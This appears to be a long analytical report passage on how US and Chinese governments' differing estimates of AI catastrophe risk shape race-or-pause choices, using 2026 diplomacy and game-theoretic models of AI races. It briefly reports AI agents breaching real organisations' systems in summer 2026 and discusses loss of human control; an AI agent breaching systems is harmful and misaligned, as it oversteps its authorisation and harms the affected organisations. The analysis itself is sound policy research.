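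In the 2023 project, a highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. This finding is harder to explain by ordinary stubbornness. Rosenberg and colleagues think it is probably because people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons. Yet both groups had just heard thoughtful people on the other side give very different estimates and had barely changed their own. The groups seem to have disagreed about whose opinions are evidence, as the two governments did in the containment example adapted from Gul. If so, their priors differed about people as well as about AI.

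For governments, this suggests that the choice of experts matters more than the number of meetings. A Chinese scientist whom the leadership in Beijing already trusted might quickly change minds there, even where a delegation of the best American scientists could fail.

### The gap since 2023

AI systems have become much more capable since these projects ended, but nobody appears to have asked the same two groups the same questions again. The evidence that concern has spread is stronger than the evidence that people's estimates have converged.

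*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. It cites open letters from 2023, an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans took a similar view. Much of this evidence is from 2023, and none of it measures disagreement. A petition can gain thousands of signatures without changing the views of people who refuse to sign.

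The same paper cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. Roussel and colleagues draw on this survey and an earlier one to set the risk at 15 percent for both states in their model of an AI race. Using a single figure simplifies the model, but the researchers surveyed did not agree on one.

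Well-known individuals differ even more. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, reproduces estimates from a list on Wikipedia. They range from 0 percent for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which probably means "too small to worry about", to more than 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to study the danger. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 percent, but his figure includes deliberate misuse. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, raised his estimate from 20 percent in 2021 to 80 percent in 2023. The list mixes years and definitions, so it cannot show a trend, but it does show that people who know the technology well hold estimates across almost the whole range.

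In the summer of 2026, AI agents breached the systems of real organisations. These breaches are a better test of whether evidence can narrow the gap between estimates than anything in the 2023 discussions, because the skeptics had said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would.

Even so, the breaches would probably not close the gap. Suppose both groups had kept their 2023 estimates and agreed that the breaches multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 4, like an incident in the earlier example. The skeptical median would rise only from 0.12 to about 0.5 percent. After four such events, it would be about 24 percent, while the concerned group's median would be about 98 percent. The skeptics could also reply that breaking into a computer network is far from ending civilisation, and multiply their odds by much less than 4.

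### What Washington and Beijing have said

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin government talks on AI, which gives the two governments a formal place to discuss the breaches. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the aim was in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. A government could want this even if it thought there was no chance of losing control of its own systems.

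Xi visited Washington in September. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. The two sides still agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

The channel could turn private evidence into shared evidence, but its value depends on details that the White House left out. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. If each government decides for itself what is serious, the less worried one will probably report less. The other would then have to guess whether a month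 without reports meant that nothing had happened.

Bessent came close to describing a loss of control when he listed "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" as a possible topic for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. His list also included the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, a worry that dates back to May. The item on uncontrollable agents may be a reaction to the summer's breaches.

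In November, he told an audience at the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The methods would be useful, but the test results would tell each side more about why the other holds its estimate.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump, who was there for an Asia-Pacific economic summit, said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements"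 and that "we have to watch it".

Trump's position was not entirely consistent. That week he said that both he and Xi wanted AI regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that neither side put this in a written statement. The agreement is little evidence of how likely either leader thinks a loss of control is, because a laboratory could lose control of a model unrelated to weapons even if a general approved every strike.

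### What could explain the difference

Xi sounds more worried than Trump, but neither man's statement is a reliable guide to the probability he assigns to catastrophe. No government would call for AI to escape human control, so Beijing could have issued Xi's sentence whether it put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent or 0.1 percent. Trump's "almost completely good" is harder to reconcile with a 20 percent chance, if he meant it literally, but he was speaking publicly at an economic summit and may have had investors in mind.

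Each government's statements also suit its position in the race. American laboratories are ahead, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Rules that slowed everyone down would hurt the leader more, so China has a reason to ask for them and the United States has a reason to refuse, whatever they believe about the danger. Either government's concern would be much more convincing if it pressed for strict limits while its own country was ahead.

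Different stakes could also produce the same behaviour. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Someone who believes this may want to race even if the risk of catastrophe is high. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all others. Like people who fear extinction, its supporters mostly expect fast progress, but they think the developers can keep control. A government that accepts the doctrine has both a greater reason to race and a lower estimate of the risk. An outsider who sees it racing can't tell how much each contributes.

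A low estimate doesn't have to lead to racing either. One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity dies were both "too damn high", so policy should be the same in either case.

Secret evidence could also be part of the explanation. Washington probably knows more about the most advanced unreleased models, since American companies build them. If tests of those models were reassuring, a better-informed Washington would be calmer than Beijing even with the same prior. If the results were alarming, we would expect Washington to sound more worried than it does, unless it was hiding them. Sharing the results in the new dialogue would help settle this. If Beijing saw reassuring results and became less worried, unequal information explained at least part of the difference.

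For now, nobody can show that the two governments have different priors, and the argument that they do is indirect. If 22 people with a shared definition, a moderator and weeks of paid time could not agree, two governments that distrust each other might well fail to agree for similar reasons. But the governments' statements do not establish that they disagree in the first place.

### Splits inside each country

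Opinions within the United States differ more than Trump's and Xi's statements do. Three days after the Shenzhen meeting, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Xi has asked for much less. Most of the people on the Wikipedia list work in the United States or for American companies, and their estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100 percent.

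China may be just as divided. Its leader and foreign ministry use similar wording about human control and cooperation, so outsiders can't tell from their statements how many people in the government privately reject the official position. American analysts could easily mistake this public unity for a single Chinese estimate. Chinese analysts, by contrast, can find an American official or executive to support almost any view of what Washington believes.

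Even within the Trump administration, Bessent has disagreed with the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over restrictions on AI chips. Their dispute is about how to compete with China, but it shows that cabinet members can push for different AI policies. Republicans also suffered setbacks in the November 2026 midterm elections. If politicians who share Ansari's view gained control of American policy, the US government could go from sounding less worried than the Chinese government to sounding far more worried, without either government learning anything new about AI.

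## What happens in a race when each side knows the other's estimate and rejects it?

When two powers openly disagree about the danger of AI, the less worried one usually decides whether they race. If it thinks the risk is low enough, it races whatever its rival does. The more worried power often races too, because it thinks falling behind would be even worse. Nearly all published models of AI races give both sides the same estimate of the risk, so few of them cover this case.

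Suppose governments A and B have the same evidence. Each knows the other's estimate but attributes their disagreement to different priors, so neither changes its own estimate. They choose at the same time whether to race or pause.

### A race-or-pause game

Each government uses its own probability, p, that a race between the two ends in catastrophe. If only one of them races, the probability falls to 0.8p. There are then fewer dangerous systems, but the remaining racer can still lose control of one. Winning alone is worth 1 and losing is worth −1. A mutual pause and a tied race are both worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −9 to both, whoever caused it. (The game and its numbers are invented, not taken from a published model.)

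A government that races while its rival pauses can expect

$$(1 - 0.8p)\cdot 1 + 0.8p\cdot(-9) = 1 - 8p$$

The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 1 − 8p | −9p |
| Pause | 0 | −1 − 6.4p |

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 1 − 8p is above zero, or p below 12.5 percent. If the rival races, racing is better when −9p is above −1 − 6.4p, or p below about 38.5 percent. So a government whose p is below 12.5 percent always races, and one whose p is above about 38.5 percent always pauses. In between, it does whatever its rival does.

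| | B below 12.5% | B from 12.5 to 38.5% | B above 38.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A below 12.5%** | both race | both race | only A races |
| **A from 12.5 to 38.5%** | both race | both race or both pause | both pause |
| **A above 38.5%** | only B races | both pause | both pause |

Now let A's estimate be 25 percent and B's 1 percent. B prefers to race whatever A does, so it races. A expects −2.25 if it races too and −2.6 if it pauses, so it races. By A's estimate, both governments have entered a race that is more than twice as bad for each of them as losing to the other. A's choice is still rational, because pausing would lower the risk only from 25 to 20 percent and would give B the lead if things went well.

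*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the race-or-pause game, they would tolerate any risk up to 38.5 percent.

B is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever A does. People who favour racing think both powers are in this position, a view that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and dispute in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). A, however, would gladly pause if B did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a similar position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he said "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

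*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. If A and B each entered their own figure and applied it to both sides, A would see a game in which a mutual pause could hold and B would see a prisoner's dilemma, but neither would be the game they are actually in.

A modeller who gave both sides the average of their estimates would be too optimistic about a mutual pause. Two governments that both put the risk at 13 percent, the average of 25 and 1, could sustain one, but with estimates of 25 and 1 percent they can't, because B would always break it.

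A pause between two governments at 13 percent would be fragile, though, because each would pause only if it was at least 94 percent sure that the other would too. At 25 percent, each government would need to be only 26 percent sure.

A's estimate can move anywhere between 12.5 and 38.5 percent without changing what either government does. If it rises above 38.5 percent, A pauses and B wins the race. At 40 percent, for example, A expects −3.56 from pausing and −3.6 from racing, while B, by its own estimate, expects 0.92 from racing alone. If A's estimate stayed at 25 percent and B's rose from 1 to 13 percent, a mutual pause would become possible.

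The order of moves also matters. If B had to choose first, publicly and irreversibly, it would know that A would copy its choice. B would then pause, because a mutual pause is worth 0 and a mutual race is worth −0.09 by B's own estimate. But if a tied race brought economic benefits worth just 0.1, B would race instead. If A had to choose first, B would race whatever A did, so A would race too. Whether a treaty could make B choose first is a separate question.

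### Different priors act like different payoffs

Someone who watched only this one game could not tell whether B thought catastrophe unlikely or minded it less. A twin of B could accept A's estimate of 25 percent but have different values, counting winning as 1.24, losing as −1.24 and catastrophe as −0.36. If both sides race, the twin expects 0.25 × (−0.36) = −0.09, the same as B. If the twin races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, and it expects 0.8 × 1.24 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.92, again the same as B. If it pauses while A races, it expects −1.064, as B would. The twin and B therefore make the same choice in every situation the game allows.

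The twin's values come from a general rule. Let $p_A(\omega)$ and $p_B(\omega)$ be the probabilities that the governments assign to an outcome ω, and let $u_B(\omega)$ be what that outcome is worth to B. Then

$$\sum_\omega p_B(\omega)\,u_B(\omega) = \sum_\omega p_A(\omega)\left[\frac{p_B(\omega)}{p_A(\omega)}\,u_B(\omega)\right]$$

The left side is B's expected payoff, and the right side is the expected payoff of a hypothetical government with A's probabilities and the payoffs in square brackets. B thinks catastrophe is 1/25 as likely as A does, so the hypothetical government counts it as 1/25 as bad. The rule works for any game, as long as A does not rule out an outcome that B considers possible.

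When neither side has private information, a theorem about rivals with the same beliefs and different payoffs can be turned into one about rivals with different priors. This is useful because several published models let players value victory differently, but few let them disagree about the risk. When the sides do have private information, the rewritten payoffs might have to depend on secret test results, and such payoffs would be hard to describe as anyone's values.

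The twin and B begin to differ once new evidence arrives. Suppose both governments see an incident that multiplies the odds of danger by 4. A's estimate rises to 57 percent and B's to 4, so A now pauses and B races alone. After a second incident, A's estimate is 84 percent and B's is 14. B is now in the range where it copies its rival, so both governments pause, even though the gap between their estimates has grown from 24 points before the incidents to 70.

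The twin would still be racing after two incidents. By then it accepts A's estimate of 84 percent, but with the values above it still expects a payoff of 0.16 from racing alone. An analyst in A who mistook B's optimism for indifference to disaster would therefore expect B to keep racing, and might advise against trying to persuade it.

The distinction between different priors and different values also matters for judging the outcome. If the governments agreed on the risk but had different values, each would be the authority on its own loss from the race. With different priors, A says that both of them lose 2.25 from the race, and B says 0.09. They value a catastrophe equally, so these figures conflict, and an outsider cannot say how wasteful the race is without making a judgment about the risk.

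### What a rival's decision to race reveals

Under a common prior, seeing a rival race is reassuring. Suppose both governments put the chance that a race would end in catastrophe at 25 percent, and B then runs a secret test. The test gives an alarming result 80 percent of the time if a race would end in catastrophe and 20 percent of the time if it would not. An alarming result raises B's estimate to 57 percent, and a clean one lowers it to about 8 percent. B pauses if the result is alarming and races if it is clean, whatever it expects A to do, so A can take B's racing as evidence of a clean result.

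A's satellites show B building data centres at full speed, and B does not know that A can see them. A infers that B's test was clean, and its own estimate also falls to about 8 percent. It then races with an expected loss of 0.69. If the satellites had shown B pausing, A would have concluded that the test was alarming, raised its estimate to 57 percent and paused.

Under open disagreement, the same satellite pictures give A no new information about the danger. A already knew that B put the probability of danger at 1 percent and that a government with that estimate would race. B was certain to race whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and A's estimate stays at 25 percent. A races, with an expected loss of 2.25.

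An outsider would see two governments racing in both cases. A would be as worried as before and would still want a mutual pause, but an outsider who assumed a common prior might conclude that A had followed B because B's confidence had reassured it.

A could also misjudge why B is confident. If A believes that B's confidence rests on secret tests when B is only optimistic by temperament, A will lower its estimate for no good reason. If A attributes B's confidence to temperament when B has a clean test, A will ignore valuable evidence. Each government therefore needs to know both how confident its rival is and why.

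B's conduct would also be less informative if B knew A was watching. After a clean test, B could pause to make A think the result was alarming. A would then pause too, and B would expect 0 instead of −0.69. But if B paused after either result, A would learn nothing from the pause.

### When one side's pause lowers the risk

The race-or-pause game leaves out differences in capability. Roussel and colleagues include them in a model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states and on σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. A state that pauses can still win, but racing improves its chances. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

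Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so damaging that both states pause. In Preemption, both race because they fear falling behind more than they fear disaster. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state expects the other to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

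For two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once C is above about 1.6. Once C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever its rival does. If σ doubles to 0.2, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speed is less likely to decide who wins.

Roussel and colleagues leave different beliefs to future work, though they expect them to matter. Their formulas are easy to extend if the boost from racing stays as it is and each state i has its own estimate, $r_i$, of the risk when a racing state wins. Write P for the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and b for the boost, which is 0.15/σ. The state is willing to join a mutual pause if

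$$r_i(1 + C) \ge W(1 - P)(1 - e^{-b})$$

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

$$\frac{r_i}{1 - r_i}(1 + C) \ge W(1 - P)(e^{b} - 1)$$

The first condition depends on the risk and the cost only through the product $r_i(1 + C)$, which is another instance of the equivalence of priors and payoffs. A state that puts the risk at 15 percent and the cost at 4 is therefore as willing to join a pause as one that puts the risk at 5 percent and the cost at 14.

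If C = 4, W and σ are as before, and the states are evenly matched, a state always races when its estimate is below about 8 percent, copies its rival between 8 and 26 percent, and always pauses above 26 percent. If both states hold the published estimate of 15 percent, they are in the world of Trust, and diplomacy could bring about a mutual pause. If A's estimate is 25 percent and B's is 1 percent, both race, and more trust would not help because B would break a pause even if it expected A to keep it.

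If C is 9, the two limits fall to about 4 and 15 percent, so A pauses while B races. In the published model, such a split requires one state to be ahead. Here it happens between equals, because A is too worried to race and B is hardly worried.

### When one side's pause changes nothing

In the race-or-pause game, A's pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. If the pause did not change the risk, A would race at any estimate p below 100 percent. Racing against B would still give A −9p, while pausing would give −1 − 8p, because the catastrophe would be just as likely and A would get −1 instead of 0 if it did not happen.

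Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of AGI deployment around this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all human mental work. The first player to deploy it pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, gets most of its value V. The second player gets a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. Let π be the probability that the system is safe and D the cost of ruin. The leader's and follower's payoffs are

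$$L = (1 - S)\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I$$

$$F = S\pi V - (1 - \pi)D$$

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. It therefore drops out when a player compares leading with following, and each prefers to deploy first as soon as V exceeds

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1 - 2S)\pi}$$

D does not appear in this threshold, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. But deployment is worth its expected cost to the leader only once V exceeds

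$$V_S = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{(1 - S)\pi}$$

Between the two thresholds, players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows with D. In Tan's comparison, nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that does not attack survives. The damage from war then counts only against attacking, so greater damage makes an attack less attractive.

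Tan's main model gives both players the same π. Suppose instead that A puts the risk of ruin at 25 percent and B at 1 percent, whoever deploys. Let I be 10, D be 1,000 and S be zero. D still cancels out when each government compares leading with following, so A prefers to lead once V passes 13.3, and B once V passes 10.1. They differ far more about whether deployment is worthwhile. B thinks it is once V passes about 20, while A doesn't think so until V reaches about 347. If V were 100, A would expect a net loss from deployment but would still deploy rather than let B, which would expect a net gain, do it first.

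Tan does consider one kind of disagreement, in which a player believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an added attraction, the "saviour premium":

$$D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

With the figures above, an advantage of one percentage point is worth 10, which covers the cost of deployment, so the player would want to deploy first even if the system had no economic value.

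Open disagreement could easily produce this premium. If B thinks the risk is 1 percent, A may expect B to skimp on testing and conclude that the world is safer if A gets there first, so A's worry would give it a reason to hurry. B might believe that its own engineers are better, and then both would rush, each thinking the world is safer if it wins. Tan suggests that differences in safety could arise because players invest different amounts in safety research. Governments that disagree about the danger might well invest different amounts, which would give the more worried one a good reason to distrust the other's precautions.

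How far Tan's result applies depends on whether holding back lowers the risk. In the comparison between leading and following, somebody always deploys at once. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide beforehand whether to cooperate, and restraint can be stable if a disaster would be bad enough. If A's pause gave safety researchers more time or persuaded B to wait, the severity of ruin would affect A's choice.

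In the race-or-pause game, a pause that halved the risk would put both limits at 20 percent, so A would pause alone at 25 percent. A government deciding whether to pause therefore has to estimate how much its own pause would reduce the risk, and the two governments may disagree about that too.

One of Tan's remedies is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. The share needed to close the suicide region depends on π. With the same figures, Tan's formula gives 49 percent using A's estimate of π and 33 percent using B's, so if B proposed 33 percent, A would think it left both sides with too strong a reason to rush.

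*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competitors may race at an expected loss. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for them below a critical market size, but above it they race even though the payoff is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

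If firms or governments disagreed about the risk, they would also disagree about whether the market had passed the critical size. A might think everyone was racing at a loss while B thought the race was paying off. The paper does not examine this disagreement, which would make joint action harder because only A would think there was a problem to solve.

According to the University of Chicago, the model also suggests that a firm can slow its competitors by credibly committing to more safety. In the race-or-pause game, this would work if the competitor's estimate was in the range where it copies its rival. B, whose estimate is 1 percent, would take A's commitment as a chance to win. If B could trade speed for safety in smaller steps, it might slow down a little once A was less of a threat, but its low estimate would give it little reason to spend the time on safety.

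According to the account, firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would relieve the pressure to cut corners. A government in A's position has the same motive, so asking for a joint pause is consistent with racing as fast as it can.

### The most reckless player sets the level

In some models, the risk depends only on the most advanced or least restricted system in the world, so a more cautious player cannot lower that risk by holding back.

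In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in the contest for a prize. But if any player goes beyond an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe with a payoff of −1. The probability of catastrophe, F(x), depends only on x, the loosest level any player chooses.

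A player with tighter restrictions than its rival can loosen them without adding to the risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. In any equilibrium without randomisation, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction. The player who values the prize most determines how strict that level can be, because that player has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further. The others match that level even if they care little about winning.

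In Polborn's numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to x. Suppose two players each value the prize at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If a small technological advantage improves a player's odds only moderately (an exponent of 3 in the contest formula), the safest equilibrium has a catastrophe risk of 6.7 percent. If a small advantage is almost decisive (an exponent of 30), the risk is about 42 percent. As long as no player values the prize more than they fear the catastrophe, the risk is highest with two players, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among more players. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the number of players, because in their model a more crowded industry moves a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed.

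Polborn's players disagree about the value of winning but share the function F. The argument that they all choose the same level still holds if they disagree about F, because whatever a player believes about the risk, it cannot lower it while a rival has looser restrictions, so it will loosen its own to match. Suppose A thinks every level is three times as dangerous as B does, and both value the prize at 0.1. B's estimate then determines the safest equilibrium. With an exponent of 3, B puts the risk there at 6.7 percent and A puts it at 20 percent. A rival that shared A's view of the danger but valued the prize at 0.4 would have the same effect on A. The most reckless player can therefore be the one that values winning most or the one that is most optimistic about the risk.

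Polborn begins with a real disagreement about a shared catastrophe. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, while Hans Bethe was convinced that it would not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any such chance. He later decided to accept a risk of up to about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. A German leader with Compton's first opinion and an American leader with Bethe's would have been much like A and B if each had known what the other thought.

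*Racing to Ruin* shows how far such a race goes when firms can watch each other. The two firms advance their technology until they stop, and stopping is irreversible. Developing the leading technology risks a disaster that ends all profits, and both firms know how large that risk is at every stage. Once the risk per unit of time exceeds the percentage rate at which scaling up raises a firm's profits, the firm would like to stop, provided its rival stops too.

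Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond the point where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to stop. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The race also cannot end before the point where a monopolist would stop.

Suppose A and B have different estimates of the risk, which the paper does not allow. Each year of development raises a player's profits by 5 percent, whatever the other does. A thinks the annual risk of disaster grows by 1 percentage point a year, and B thinks it grows by a quarter of a point. On its own, A would stop after 5 years, having run a 12 percent risk of disaster by its own estimate, and B would stop after 20 years. Since B goes on regardless, A gains nothing by stopping early. It keeps up with B for 20 years, by which time A's estimate of the total risk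 is 86 percent. B then stops at the time it prefers, and perfect monitoring lets A stop immediately afterward.

Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. The firms can race at top speed or keep pace with safety, which the paper calls pacing.

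The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single measure of how dangerous it is to race. Of racing at every stage and permanent pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only pacing is when it is above (1 − g)α, and both are in between. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Suppose A puts the hazard at 1.1 and B at 0.1. Their average, 0.6, falls in the range where both equilibria exist, so a model with that as the shared estimate would allow pacing. But the paper's proof that low risk rules out permanent pacing requires only one firm to have a low estimate. By racing forever, that firm can guarantee itself more than it would get from pacing, whatever its rival does, so B would stop pacing. If the two start level, A's best reply to a rival that always races is to race as well, even if A thinks the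 hazard is 100. B is already at the front, so slowing down would reduce A's profits without making anyone safer.

Secrecy makes this worse. The paper finds that when the risk is in the middle range and firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, pacing may survive only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough. A long delay lets a cheat build a large lead before its rival can respond. If estimates differed, the less worried side would need a shorter delay to deter it, because it would see less danger in cheating. A monitoring system fast enough to deter A might therefore be too slow to keep B from breaking away.

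*Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that suspect each other of being a "crazy type" that never stops. If detection is imperfect and trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can make things worse at intermediate trust, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

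A rational rival with a low enough estimate of the risk would behave just like the crazy type, so convincing A that B's leaders are sane would do little to reassure it. A would need to know how dangerous B believes the race to be. The analysis so far has assumed that A knows B's estimate exactly, which no real government does.

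## How reliable are equilibrium predictions without a common prior?

Without a common prior, an analyst can still predict confidently what a government will do if one choice is best for it whatever its rival does. Predictions are much less reliable when each government would pause only if it expected the other to pause. The outcome then depends on what the governments believe about each other, and with different priors those beliefs need not be consistent.

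### What equilibrium asks of the players

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the strategies the others actually use. Aumann asked why a player should expect the others to play their equilibrium strategies. A will play its strategy only if it thinks B will do the same, and B faces the same question about A. Aumann wrote that many people would find this "a plain old circular argument".

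His 1987 paper justifies a looser kind of equilibrium instead. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of choices from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Aumann's example is the game of chicken. Here, two governments each decide whether to yield or press ahead with a risky deployment, and A's payoff comes first:

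| | B yields | B presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A presses ahead | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator is equally likely to pick each of the three combinations in which at least one government yields. If the mediator tells A to press ahead, A knows that B has been told to yield, so it obeys and gets 7. If the mediator tells A to yield, A thinks B is equally likely to yield or press ahead. A then gets 4 on average by yielding and 3.5 by pressing ahead, so it obeys again. Each government expects 5, more than the 4⅔ it would get in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise independently.

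The governments can reach a correlated equilibrium without a real mediator. Aumann proved that players' choices form such an equilibrium if they share a prior and it is common knowledge that each makes the best choice given its information. The states in his model also describe the players' own choices, so the shared prior supplies the joint probabilities that a mediator would otherwise set. Each player's choice is best within each of its information groups, so it is also best on average across the groups, weighted by the common prior, and no player can expect to do better by responding differently to its information.

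In the chicken game, a government presses ahead only if it thinks the other is at least twice as likely to yield as to press ahead. Under a common prior, each outcome in which only one government presses ahead must therefore be at least twice as likely as a collision, so the probability of a collision is at most 20 percent.

Without a common prior, a collision between two rational powers can be certain. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) assumes only common knowledge of rationality. A choice is rationalizable if it is best given some belief about the rival's choices, provided that belief includes only choices the rival could justify in the same way, and so on without end. Power A can press ahead because it expects power B to yield, and it can expect this because it thinks B expects A to press ahead. B can reason the same way with the roles reversed.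 Both then press ahead and collide, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Brandenburger and Dekel proved that rationalizability is equivalent to a kind of equilibrium with different priors, called an a posteriori equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player's choice must be best given the information it has seen, even in situations it had considered impossible. Without that condition, player A could plan a foolish response to an emergency it thinks will never happen, and player B, which thinks the emergency is likely, could base its strategy on that response.

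Aumann used a zero-sum game with three choices for each player to show how little an analyst can learn from equilibria without a common prior. If both play soundly, the first player wins 1 and the second loses 1. With different priors, both can expect to win 3, because each is confident that it has guessed the other's move. Two intelligence services could easily be that confident about each other. Aumann thought that allowing different priors hid the conflict of interest that game theory is meant to analyse.

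Predictions are possible without a common prior. Brandenburger and Dekel found that, with two players, a Nash equilibrium also follows if each player's forecast of the other stays the same whatever private information the player receives. This is a strange assumption for governments with spies, whose forecasts of each other change with the latest intelligence report. Tan and Werlang give a three-player example in which everyone's prior is common knowledge and behaviour may still not fit a Nash equilibrium.

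### Could rivals learn each other's strategies but not the danger?

In the race-or-pause game, governments A and B disagreed about the danger, but each correctly foresaw what the other would do. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) argue in *Learning to play Bayesian games* that this combination is hard to justify. Players who have watched each other long enough to learn each other's strategies will usually have seen enough to correct their priors as well.

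One of their examples can be adapted to AI. A third country's regulator tests every new model and licenses the half that pass. Before each verdict, A and B each choose between a safe plan worth 0.75 and a gamble. A's gamble is worth 1 if the model is licensed and 0 if it is refused, and B's is worth 1 if the model is refused and 0 if it is licensed. A thinks 90 percent of models pass, and B thinks 90 percent fail. Both know the regulator's strategy, so each expects 0.9 from gambling and chooses to gamble. This is a Nash equilibrium with different priors. But once they have watched enough verdicts, both will see that their gambles are worth only 0.5 on average and switch to the safe plan.

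Dekel and colleagues describe the end point of such learning as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best given its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. If players eventually see the facts they disagreed about, only correct beliefs can survive, so all players end up with the same beliefs. In the regulator example, the players see only one another's choices, but they still end up acting as if their priors were correct, because each player's payoff depends only on what the players do. If players observe nothing, almost any behaviour can survive, so equilibrium is little help in predicting what they will do.

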